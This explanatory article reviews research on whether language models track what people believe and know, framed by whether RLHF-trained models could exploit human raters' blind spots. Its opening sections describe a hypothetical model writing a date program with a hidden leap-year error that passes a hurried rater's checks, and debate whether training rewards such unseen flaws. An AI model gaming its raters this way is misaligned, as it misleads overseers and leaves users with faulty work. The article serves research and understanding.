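# False-belief and knowledge tracking in language models, and what it takes to exploit a rater's blind spots

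## What does it mean to track what someone knows, and why would it matter for raters?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and so predict or influence what they do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s in apes, children and adults, often by testing whether a subject can predict what a person with outdated information will do. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and disagree about what the answers show. The subject matters in practice because developers train these models partly on the approval of human raters, who sometimes overlook things.

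Suppose a rater has ten minutes to judge a program that a language model wrote to count the days between two dates. She tries three pairs of dates from a non-leap year, finds that the results match a calendar, and approves the program. But the program treats every February as 28 days long, so it gives the wrong count whenever a leap day falls between the two dates.

The model might produce such a program because it knows that the rater is short of time, will test familiar dates, and will be convinced by three right answers. It might also know nothing about her. Human programmers often forget leap years, so the model may have picked up the mistake from their code, and her approval left it uncorrected.

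### How approval becomes training

Developers usually train language models on raters' verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces several outputs for the same request, and raters, who are people or, in some systems, other models, mark which outputs they approve or which of two they prefer. Training needs far more outputs than developers can pay people to read, so they fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts by giving each output a score r. In the most common version, developers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring output A to output B is as close as possible to 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88 percent. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Keller and Eisenmann (2026),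 in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the result as a model that gives the preferred responses more consistently.

These steps use the rater's verdict in place of a measure of correctness, which works as long as raters can tell correct programs from faulty ones. A blind spot is a kind of flaw that a rater approves because they cannot see it, do not check for it or lack the knowledge to spot it. The leap-year error is one of this rater's blind spots. She gives the faulty program the same verdict as a correct one, so her verdict does not lead the algorithm to favor the correct one. But she rejects a program that crashes on every input. If the model often fails to write a correct program, training on her approval therefore favors the failures she cannot see. Experimenters have since tested a similar setting with human raters and programming problems.

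### The story of the moved object

To find out whether a model can track what a rater knows, we need a test that separates what a person believes from what is true. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic one in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The child hearing the story must say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the first cupboard, because he didn't see his mother move the chocolate. In a false-belief task like this one, a character's belief differs from the facts, and the subject must say what the character thinks or will do.

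The paper's abstract, reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57 percent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of the failure, because when four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten where the object started only about a fifth of the time.

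Wimmer and Perner were studying how children understand deception, so their stories continued with the character wanting either to mislead a rival about the object or to tell a friend the truth. Maxi wrongly thinks the chocolate is in the first cupboard, so to mislead a rival he will point to the second, where the chocolate actually is. A child who reasons only from the chocolate's real location gets this backward. Children who had answered the search question correctly also answered this one correctly 85 percent of the time, whatever their age. Keller and Eisenmann follow Wimmer and Perner in linking deception to theory of mind, because deceiving on purpose requires making the other person's wrong belief a step in one's own plan. That is a demanding standard, and the leap-year program leaves the rater with a wrong belief whether or not anything in the model had her belief as a goal.

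Belief tracking means keeping a record of what each person believes, separate from what is true, and updating it as events unfold. A right answer about Maxi is weak evidence of this on its own, because a subject could get it by always naming the first place mentioned. A true-belief control tests for this shortcut. It uses the same cupboards and the same move, but Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches. He will now go to the second cupboard, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

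A subject might still pass this control with a shortcut, by assuming that anyone who missed an event will get things wrong and so naming whichever cupboard is empty. With only two cupboards, that rule gives the right answer in both stories. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on how people and animals understand other minds, describes a version of the task in which the shortcut fails. Maxi's sister takes the chocolate out of the red cupboard while he is away, eats some, thinks about using the green cupboard and puts the rest back in the red one. Maxi's belief is still true, though only by luck. Children of four to six, an age at which many pass the standard task, fail to predict that he will look in the red cupboard.

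| What the subject does | Moved while Maxi is away | Moved while Maxi watches | Taken out and put back while Maxi is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the first cupboard | right | wrong | right |
| Names the cupboard that holds the chocolate | wrong | right | right |
| Names the empty cupboard if Maxi missed something, otherwise the full one | right | right | wrong |
| Tracks Maxi's belief | right | right | right |

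The children's errors fit the third row, so some of those who pass the classic task may be following a rule about ignorance. The same may be true of any other subject that takes the test, so a set of stories is a better test the more shortcuts it rules out.

Test designers also vary the depth of the question. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the tests, measures depth by how many attributions of a mental state the answer requires. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order, because it concerns a belief about a belief. About the rater, the first-order question is whether she thinks the program works, and a second-order question would be whether she thinks the programmer knew about leap years.

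### Access, belief and behavior

Everyday talk often doesn't separate what a person has had access to, what they believe and what they will do. The rater's access is what she saw in her ten minutes, which was the program's results for three pairs of dates with no leap day between any of them. Her belief is her conclusion that the program works, and her behavior is her verdict. These usually go together, but any one can change without the others. A more cautious rater with the same three results might believe only that the program handles ordinary years, and withhold her approval. A tired one might suspect an error and approve anyway because the time is up.

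A model could therefore have information about one of these without the others. For example, it could predict the verdict just by learning that programs which handle recent dates get approved, without tracking what the rater saw or thinks. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, a commentary on the review by Phillips and colleagues, describes a related difficulty in ordinary judgments about people. Knowledge entails true belief, so it can be hard to explain why we naturally see a given action as driven by one and not the other. Tests face the same difficulty. If a subject correctly predicts that someone who watched the chocolate move will go to the right cupboard, the subject could be attributing either knowledge or true belief to that person.

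Experiments show that animals can track what others have had access to without tracking what they believe. In one study that Phillips and colleagues review, chimpanzees competed with a rival for hidden food. They were less likely to go for the better food if the rival had seen where it ended up. They were bolder if someone had moved the food while the rival was away, and just as bold if someone had taken it out and put it back in the same container during that time. The chimpanzees distinguished an informed rival from an uninformed one, but treated a rival with a false belief the same as one who had only missed the food being taken out and put back.

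### Is knowledge the simpler thing to track?

Many philosophers have held that knowledge is belief plus other conditions, such as truth and good reasons. On that view, anyone who attributes knowledge must attribute belief first. Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge comes first. They identify knowledge by four marks. First, people can only know what is true, so an observer can only credit others with knowing what the observer also takes to be true. Second, a belief that is true by luck does not count as knowledge. Third, others can know things that the observer does not. Fourth, knowledge is not tied to a particular sense, since people can come to know things by seeing, hearing or inference.

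The evidence that tracking knowledge is more basic than tracking belief comes from several fields and varies in strength. The evidence from child development is the strongest. At six months, infants who watch someone reach for one object over another expect her to keep that preference, but only if she could see both objects when she chose. Most children can say who knows what is in a closed box at about three, and pass false-belief tasks at four or later. This order holds across several cultures, and among deaf and autistic children. Monkeys show a similar pattern. They expect a person who saw where an object went to reach there, but seem to make no prediction once the person's belief is false. The evidence on great apes is mixed, with three sets of studies supporting some grasp of false belief and several against it.

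There is also evidence from adults. Participants who read short stories and had to answer quickly were faster to judge whether a character "knows" something than whether the character "thinks" it, in both French and English. If judging knowledge required judging belief first, it should have taken longer. People also sometimes say that someone knows a thing without believing it. In one story, a student has learned the year of Queen Elizabeth's death many times but lacks confidence during the exam and writes down 1603 as a guess. Most readers said she knew the date, but few said she believed it. The evidence is weakest on whether adults register others' knowledge automatically. Critics attribute the main result to simple effects of attention, and Phillips and colleagues leave the question open.

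They also propose a reason for the order. If we don't know which of two boxes holds a ball, knowing that someone else does helps us little in predicting where that person will reach, but it helps us a lot in deciding whom to ask. On their account, the basic capacity is mainly for learning from others, and predicting them is a secondary use.

Dudley and Kovács (2021), in *Do “knowledge attributions” involve metarepresentation just like belief attributions do?*, object that attributing knowledge in this sense may not involve metarepresentation, that is, representing how someone else represents the world. The chimpanzees, for instance, might have recorded only where the rival was looking and when, without attributing any mental state. Even if a mental state is involved, Dudley and Kovács add, the four marks are not enough to tell attributions of knowledge from attributions of belief. Evidence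 in the review partly answers the first objection. Chimpanzees and macaques draw the same conclusions from what others could hear as from what they could see, which a rule about lines of sight would not cover. But a broader rule about who was in a position to notice an event would cover it, so the objection still stands.

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept that children can track something about others before they can track beliefs, but doubt that it is knowledge in the full sense. They suggest that young children and apes track what others have or have not witnessed. Full knowledge also depends on how a person understood what they witnessed. Someone who saw Clark Kent enter the house knows that Superman is inside only if she knows that the two are the same man. Children start to handle such cases at around four, about when they pass false-belief tasks.

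This distinction matters for raters because their blind spots differ in the same way. A rater who never tested a leap year lacks access to the failure, and a record of her tests would show this. If she instead read the line of code that gives February 28 days and saw nothing odd in it, she has seen the flaw without recognizing it, and a list of what she has seen would wrongly count it as something she knows about. Because one can only know what is true, a model must also represent the program as wrong in order to represent her as ignorant of the error. If the model has the calendar wrong too, it has no gap to exploit, and both of them miss the mistake.

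### Two disputes

One dispute about theory of mind is whether a language model that answers questions about Maxi correctly is tracking beliefs or using shortcuts that happen to fit the tests. Chen and colleagues describe a field divided between researchers who see promising signs of theory of mind in these models and others who find it superficial and unstable.

The other dispute is about why some outputs that raters approve in training have flaws exactly where those raters don't look. One explanation is that the model represents something about its raters, such as what they check, and that this shapes what it writes. The other is that approval alone is enough to produce this pattern, because training reinforces whatever raters approve, including outputs with flaws they don't check for.

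Whether a model can track beliefs and whether its errors exploit a rater's blind spots are separate questions. A model could perfectly track what every character in a story believes and still have picked up the leap-year error from old code, which the rater's approval then reinforced. A model that fails the Maxi false-belief task could also keep producing programs whose errors fall just outside the dates its raters test.

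## How well do language models do on tests of belief and knowledge?

Researchers were already giving false-belief stories to neural networks in 2017, but the argument about chatbots dates from 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted a paper titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. PNAS published a later version in 2024 under a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 75 percent of the false-belief tasks that Kosinski had written for the study. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reviews studies that compared models with people. Large commercial models did about as well as older children in one study and adults in another, which James Strachan and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. A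 recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the strongest models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but score lower when the format changes slightly, which is one source of the dispute over whether models rely on shortcuts.

Scores like these are hard to interpret because companies rarely disclose how large a commercial model is or what text it trained on. Researchers can't tell whether a good score came from the model's size, its later training, or having already seen the test stories.

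### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, avoided part of this problem by testing 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They reused 192 short passages that some of them had written for a 2023 study of a single GPT-3 model. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the".

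A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can see what it favors without asking it anything. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10. The log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The positive sign means the model favors the garage, where David left the wine, which is the right answer in the false-belief version. In the true-belief version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the log odds should be negative.

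Trott and colleagues used this measure to calculate accuracy, the share of passages in which the log odds have the right sign, and to test sensitivity, whether the log odds change with what David saw, whatever their sign. A model with log odds of 2 when David is away and 0.5 when he is present and sees the move is sensitive to his knowledge. But it favors the garage both times, so it gets only half the answers right.

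The 192 passages consist of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or an action such as "looks for", which place the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. A model that always repeated the last place mentioned would therefore score 50 percent.

Of the 41 models, 14 (34 percent) were sensitive to what the character knew, and all 14 shifted in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing. The best, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5 percent. The 613 people who had each completed one passage for the earlier study were right 82.7 percent of the time.

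Larger models did better, with accuracy about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of the amount of training text or of instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. But the most accurate model had less than half as many parameters as the largest in the main sample. When the group added seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, the best of those reached only 73.4 percent.

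These results show that a model can learn some sensitivity to a character's knowledge from text alone, but none of these models was as sensitive as people are. When Trott and colleagues used each model's log odds to predict the human answers, also knowing whether the character had seen the move still helped predict them. The study doesn't show how good the strongest models are, because it left out the closed commercial ones, which Trott and colleagues think might well do better.

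### What size and further training change

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the same passages on 17 open-weight models and looked at false-belief and true-belief passages separately. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move and worse when the character had seen it. Using "thinks" in the last sentence raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, while using an action such as "goes to get" had the opposite effect.

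This is clear in the OLMo 2 models, whose developers also publish the training text. The table gives the models' percentage of right answers at the end of their initial training on text. The last row averages the four conditions.

| Condition | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character missed the move, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| Character missed the move, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
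| Character saw the move, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Character saw the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but it doesn't show how strongly the wording of the sentence biases the answers. When the sentence contains "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model names the object's old location in 94 percent of the passages where the character missed the move, and in 81 percent of those where the character saw it. Its answer therefore depends somewhat on what the character saw, but more on the word "thinks". When the sentence contains "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model almost always names the object's current location.

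Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the bias to ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt it or know it is false, and "knows" when they are sure of it. A model trained on such sentences may learn that what someone "thinks" is usually wrong. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in human readers, who also named the old place more often after "thinks", by about as much as the middle of their 41 models. But what the character had seen affected people far more than it affected any of the models.

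Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from text. One form, instruction tuning, raised accuracy overall and made it depend less on the wording. Models with further training in step-by-step reasoning also did better overall than untuned ones, but the wording affected them more. They did worse on true beliefs, and worse on false beliefs when the sentence described an action. The test may underrate these models because it measures the probability of the next word and doesn't let them reason first.

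In OLMo 2, skill at tracking other people's beliefs also developed much later in training than grammar. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80 percent on a broad grammar test within its first 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on these passages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo training data and did not find the passages, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results, at least for these models.

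### Who knows what in a conversation

A story about one moved object involves one person's belief about one fact. FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues built in 2023, tests models on conversations in which participants know different parts of what was said. The model reads a conversation in which, for example, someone leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person returns. It then answers questions about what a given person believes about the missed information, which participants could answer a question about it, and who has access to it.

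FANToM's strictest score, called "All", gives credit for a set of questions only if the model answers every theory-of-mind question in it correctly. The questions in a set all depend on the same facts about who was present, so a model that tracks who heard what should get all of them right. In 2023, GPT-4 had the best model score, 12.3 percent, while graduate students scored 87.5 percent.

Scores were much higher in a 2026 rerun on 174 of the 870 sets. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The models still scored below the students, clearly so on questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows something. They did much better when they only had to choose between two descriptions of one person's belief.

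Part of this difference is arithmetic. A guess on a yes-or-no question about one person is right half the time. To list everyone who knows a fact, a model must judge every participant correctly. If it is right about each person 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the list right only about 66 percent of the time with four participants. A list question also offers no answers to choose from, so the model must work out for itself whose knowledge is in question.

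In one conversation from the rerun, Josue says that volunteering in an Ecuadorian village made him rethink what matters to him. Nathaniel then joins and tells a similar story about himself. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered that Nathaniel knew about Josue's time in Ecuador. To answer correctly, a model must notice that Nathaniel joined after Josue told his story. Claude had the whole transcript, but it treated what Josue said to the group as known to everyone who was ever in the group. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite error, leaving out people who had heard something because they had not explicitly shown that they took it in.

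The 2023 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because the rerun used a smaller sample and another language model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the grader, while Kim and colleagues graded with fixed text-matching rules. Some of FANToM's answer keys are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. When Nina comes in later, Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. The tested model answered that Collin thinks she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good a reading. But the improvement was 55 points, which is probably too large for the new grader and doubtful keys to explain fully.

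Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of progress. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models nine theory-of-mind tests, including a version of FANToM with two options per question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 77.6 percent on FANToM, while GPT-5.6 Luna, from 2026, scored 72.2 percent. Over all nine tests, the two were about level. This comparison includes only one newer model, and the models had to reply with just the label of an option.

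### Writing out the whole record

Even when a model answers an open-ended question correctly, most of its understanding of the story remains untested. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob has no reason to think the ball has moved, so he should also think that Alice believes it is in the box.

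Bawatneh and colleagues had models write out the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories, then compared these with a reference set of 22,343 statements. Their main score, F1, combines the share of a model's statements that match the reference with the share of reference statements that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.6 out of 100. Models were better at identifying a story's facts than its characters' beliefs.

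In a second task, the models labeled each reference statement, for instance as true or false, or as stated outright or implied. The best model was right about 86 percent of the time. One of the weakest labels across the models was access, meaning whether information was private to one character, shared among some or known to all, with scores from 56 to 75 percent. For a rater, the equivalent would be which information she saw in the ten minutes she had.

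Writing out characters' beliefs and answering questions about the stories were different skills. Bawatneh and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out the beliefs but last of the nine models they scored on answering questions about the same stories. They also found that some models answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

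These scores are better for comparing models than as absolute measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements, and its statements scored only 72.9 against human annotations of 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether two statements meant the same thing. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

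### Beliefs that change, and beliefs people state

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can track what someone used to believe after that person changes their mind. In one test conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that same-day booking is possible. At turn 4, the manager tells him that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about what Alex believes now, what he believed before, and when he changed his mind.

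Across six models, accuracy was 63.9 percent for the current belief and 27.7 percent for the earlier one, where guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. The models identified when the belief changed 67.5 percent of the time, so they did not simply miss the change. The gap between the two scores was smallest in the larger models, but even the best, Llama 3.3 70B, answered only 40.9 percent of the earlier-belief questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 percent, well below chance, which suggests that it favored a wrong option. Nguyen and colleagues compare the pattern to recency bias in human memory, in which new information displaces old.

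All six models are old, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Another model wrote the conversations and marked changes of belief with phrases such as "Actually" and "I just realized", which could have made the changes unusually easy to spot. The difference in results between questions about current and earlier beliefs is least likely to depend on this, since both kinds of question concern the same conversations.

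Users often tell a model directly what they believe. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests 10 models on 18 ways of stating a belief. When people said "I vaguely remember" something, models were 50 points more accurate about the belief if it was true than if it was false. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate if it was false. The paper attributes this to models checking whether the claim is correct when the question is only what the person believes. Adding a single instruction could reverse the failure, so at least some of it comes from how models interpret the question.

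### The newest models

The most recent results are in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), in which You, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their test, HopToM, covers beliefs about beliefs, and they argue that earlier tests overstated how deep such questions go. Suppose Amy and Ben together watch someone put a cake in a cupboard and then move it to the fridge. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" sounds second-order, but the move to the fridge settles both what Amy believes and what she thinks Ben believes. If Ben had left before that move, Amy would believe that the cake is in the fridge and that Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, so the model would need a different event for each belief.

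HopToM's main questions all have this property, up to fifth order. A fifth-order question involves five people, and answering it requires five separate events. In Hi-ToM, an older test with questions up to fourth order, only 2.5 percent of the fourth-order questions have it. Models answer HopToM's questions in their own words, without a list of options.

When the four models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent at first order to 20.0 percent at fourth. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92 to 32.5 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 69.5 to 16. Some of the difficulty comes from the stories, which involve secret observers, misleading reports and people who are in the room but not paying attention. Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it replies, raised the average at fourth order to 60.5 percent, and the models averaged 57.9 percent at fifth.

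People found the test hard too. In a small pilot with three stories, participants got a third of the main questions right, and about 9 percent of the fourth- and fifth-order ones. But they could not reread the stories while answering, and the models had the full text, so this is not evidence that the models are better than people at the task.

When models went wrong, they often gave the answer to a simpler question. You et al. checked this in two smaller open-weight models. On fourth-order questions, 75 percent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and half of Qwen3-32B's were correct answers to a question that stopped one or more people earlier in the chain.

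You and colleagues then split the job between the model and an ordinary program. The model read a story once and listed each event, who saw it, and who knew that they had seen it. The program looked up the answers in that list. With extended thinking on for the model's part, average accuracy at fourth order rose from 60.5 to 83.2 percent. In a separate check on 90 questions, the program got every answer right when given a correct list. The remaining errors in that check came from the model's list of who saw what, the same kind of information that models had trouble with in OmniToM.

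In all of these tests, the model answers questions about people in a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues instead had models play strategy games. GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game and better than them in another.

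## Are the right answers belief tracking or shortcuts?

Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski's paper in the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman changed details in Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answers, and gave the new versions to GPT-3.5, the model that had done best in Kosinski's tests.

In one of the stories, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. When asked to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95 percent and "popcorn" 0 percent.

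The change did have some effect. When the passage instead ended with Sam delighted at her find and the words "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" 58 percent and "chocolate" 36. Ullman first reported a wrong answer here too, but later traced it to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences. With the space, the model favored chocolate, which would not happen if it reliably tracked what Sam believes.

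Ullman made four changes to this story and four to another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the standard, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes told her to ignore the label | Popcorn | 97% |
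| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in the box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The cat is on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | The cat is in the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | 99% |

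The last row shows the simplest change, because it leaves the plot almost as it was and asks about the other person, Mark. The passage says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which might mislead a careless reader, but Mark moved the cat before he left, so he knows where he put it.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 averages about 99 percent. The failure still suggests that it memorized answers and never learned to multiply. He also thinks researchers should start by assuming that a model has no theory of mind, because people are quick to see minds where there are none.

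### From eight stories to a stress test

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) turned Ullman's changes into 183 questions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's subtle hints. The researchers also ran 15 models on five other social reasoning tests, and none did well on all of them.

GPT-4 answered 97.5 percent of the belief questions correctly in the standard moved-object stories. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them. The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7 and 71.4 percent on those two changes. On questions about the person who moved the object, text-davinci-002 scored 93.8 percent and GPT-4 scored 68.8. GPT-4 did well on one change, scoring 83.3 percent when someone told the character about the move.

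With two possible answers, a score of zero is more informative than a score near 50 percent, which guessing would produce. GPT-4 consistently gave the answer that fits the standard story, so it had learned something about such stories but applied it where it no longer held.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might do this. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their text may predict a surprising outcome, such as a character missing what is in front of her. Training to be helpful may also lead models to treat every detail as important, including a label that no longer matters.

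### Shortcuts and their controls

This table lists shortcuts that can pass a standard story, each with a control that defeats it.

| Shortcut | When it gives the right answer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last place mentioned | The story happens to name the starting place last | Vary which place comes last |
| Copy the only value given | The story names only one possible answer, or states the belief outright | Name both, and let the belief follow only from what the character saw |
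| Copy the label | The character has nothing else to go on | Make the label unreadable, or have the character write it |
| Follow a memorized story | The character leaves, the object moves and nobody tells them | Keep the plot, but let the character see or hear about the move |
| Choose the likelier place | The object starts where people usually keep such things | Swap the two places |

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the last shortcut. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because it associates forks with kitchens.

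Models can also pass a control by using a shortcut. Shapira and colleagues added true-belief stories, in which the label matches the contents, and most of the GPT models did well on them. But those stories usually name the correct contents last, so the models could have done well by repeating the last thing mentioned.

Memorization is the hardest shortcut to rule out, because a new story with different names and objects can still have an old plot. Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tests. Shapira and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing GPT-4's scores on Kosinski's stories and on 30 from an older set called ToMi. Some of the ToMi stories leave out or repeat a step so that the usual answer is wrong. GPT-4 scored 87 percent on Kosinski's stories and 52 percent on the ToMi stories, even without ToMi's second-order questions.

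Publishing a control also weakens it, because a company can train a model on the questions that earlier versions got wrong. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case, a machine that "multiplies" by looking up answers in a table and adds each problem it fails to the table. Its score keeps rising, though it never learns to multiply. They therefore recommend testing open models that no longer change. Ullman had apologized in a footnote to his 2023 paper for adding to the problem.

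### What else the altered stories test

Answering the transparent-bag story correctly takes more than tracking beliefs. The reader must infer that Sam can see through the plastic, looks at the bag while reading its label, and recognizes what she sees. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) stated these inferences in the text one at a time to find where models go wrong. They used 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels and ran each 20 times on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

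| Wording | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| The container is one that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the word was probably not the obstacle. Stating that the character looks at the container helped, but left GPT-4 below chance. Stating that she recognizes what is inside produced the large improvement. The versions about the label and about visualizing were controls for whether any extra sentence, or any mention of a mental state, would do as well, and they helped much less. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 percent with the most helpful wording.

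Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns but has no robust theory of mind. The first claim is plausible, because the wording that helped GPT-4 doesn't make the story more like the standard one. But "recognizes what is inside" nearly states the character's belief, so the model only has to look up what the container holds. The result shows that GPT-4 could use this information when given it, but not that it could work it out.

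GPT-4 failed to infer what a person believes from what they can see, and that inference isn't always correct. Anyone will recognize popcorn in a clear bag, but the rater in the leap-year example could read the faulty line and miss the error. To track what she knows, a model would have to judge what a person like her would recognize on sight.

Strachan and colleagues gave some of the altered stories to people, who also did worse than on the standard versions, though still much better than the models. In 2025, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that researchers, including Ullman, had assumed people would find these changes trivial. They recommend measuring human performance and stating what other skills each test requires.

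Wording can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly" has a label that says video. An engineer's boss then tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues point out that "confusingly" leads a reader to expect someone to be confused before the boss speaks. A child who watches puppets act out a scene gets no such hint.

These objections weaken the case against models but don't remove it. Difficult wording can explain why a model does worse than it does on the standard stories, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 did much worse than people on the same stories, or why it got the same answer wrong every time.

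### Does reasoning first help?

All the models discussed so far answered with little or no reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before they answer do better. To test them, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case newer models had trained on the originals. In one, a see-through cardboard box contains toys but is labelled "nike shoes". Models earned full, half or no credit for each answer, depending partly on their explanation. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

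| Model | Misleading or useless labels and signs (8 questions) | Character hears about the move (2) | Transparent containers (2) | "On" instead of "in" (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 69 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 81 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 88 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With so few questions, one mistake can change a score a lot, but the reasoning models clearly handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach some of the time, rather than giving it a new ability. For example, Claude with reasoning off said that Jake would believe a shoe box held Nike shoes, even though he had put toys in the box and labeled it himself. When they asked why, Claude corrected itself.

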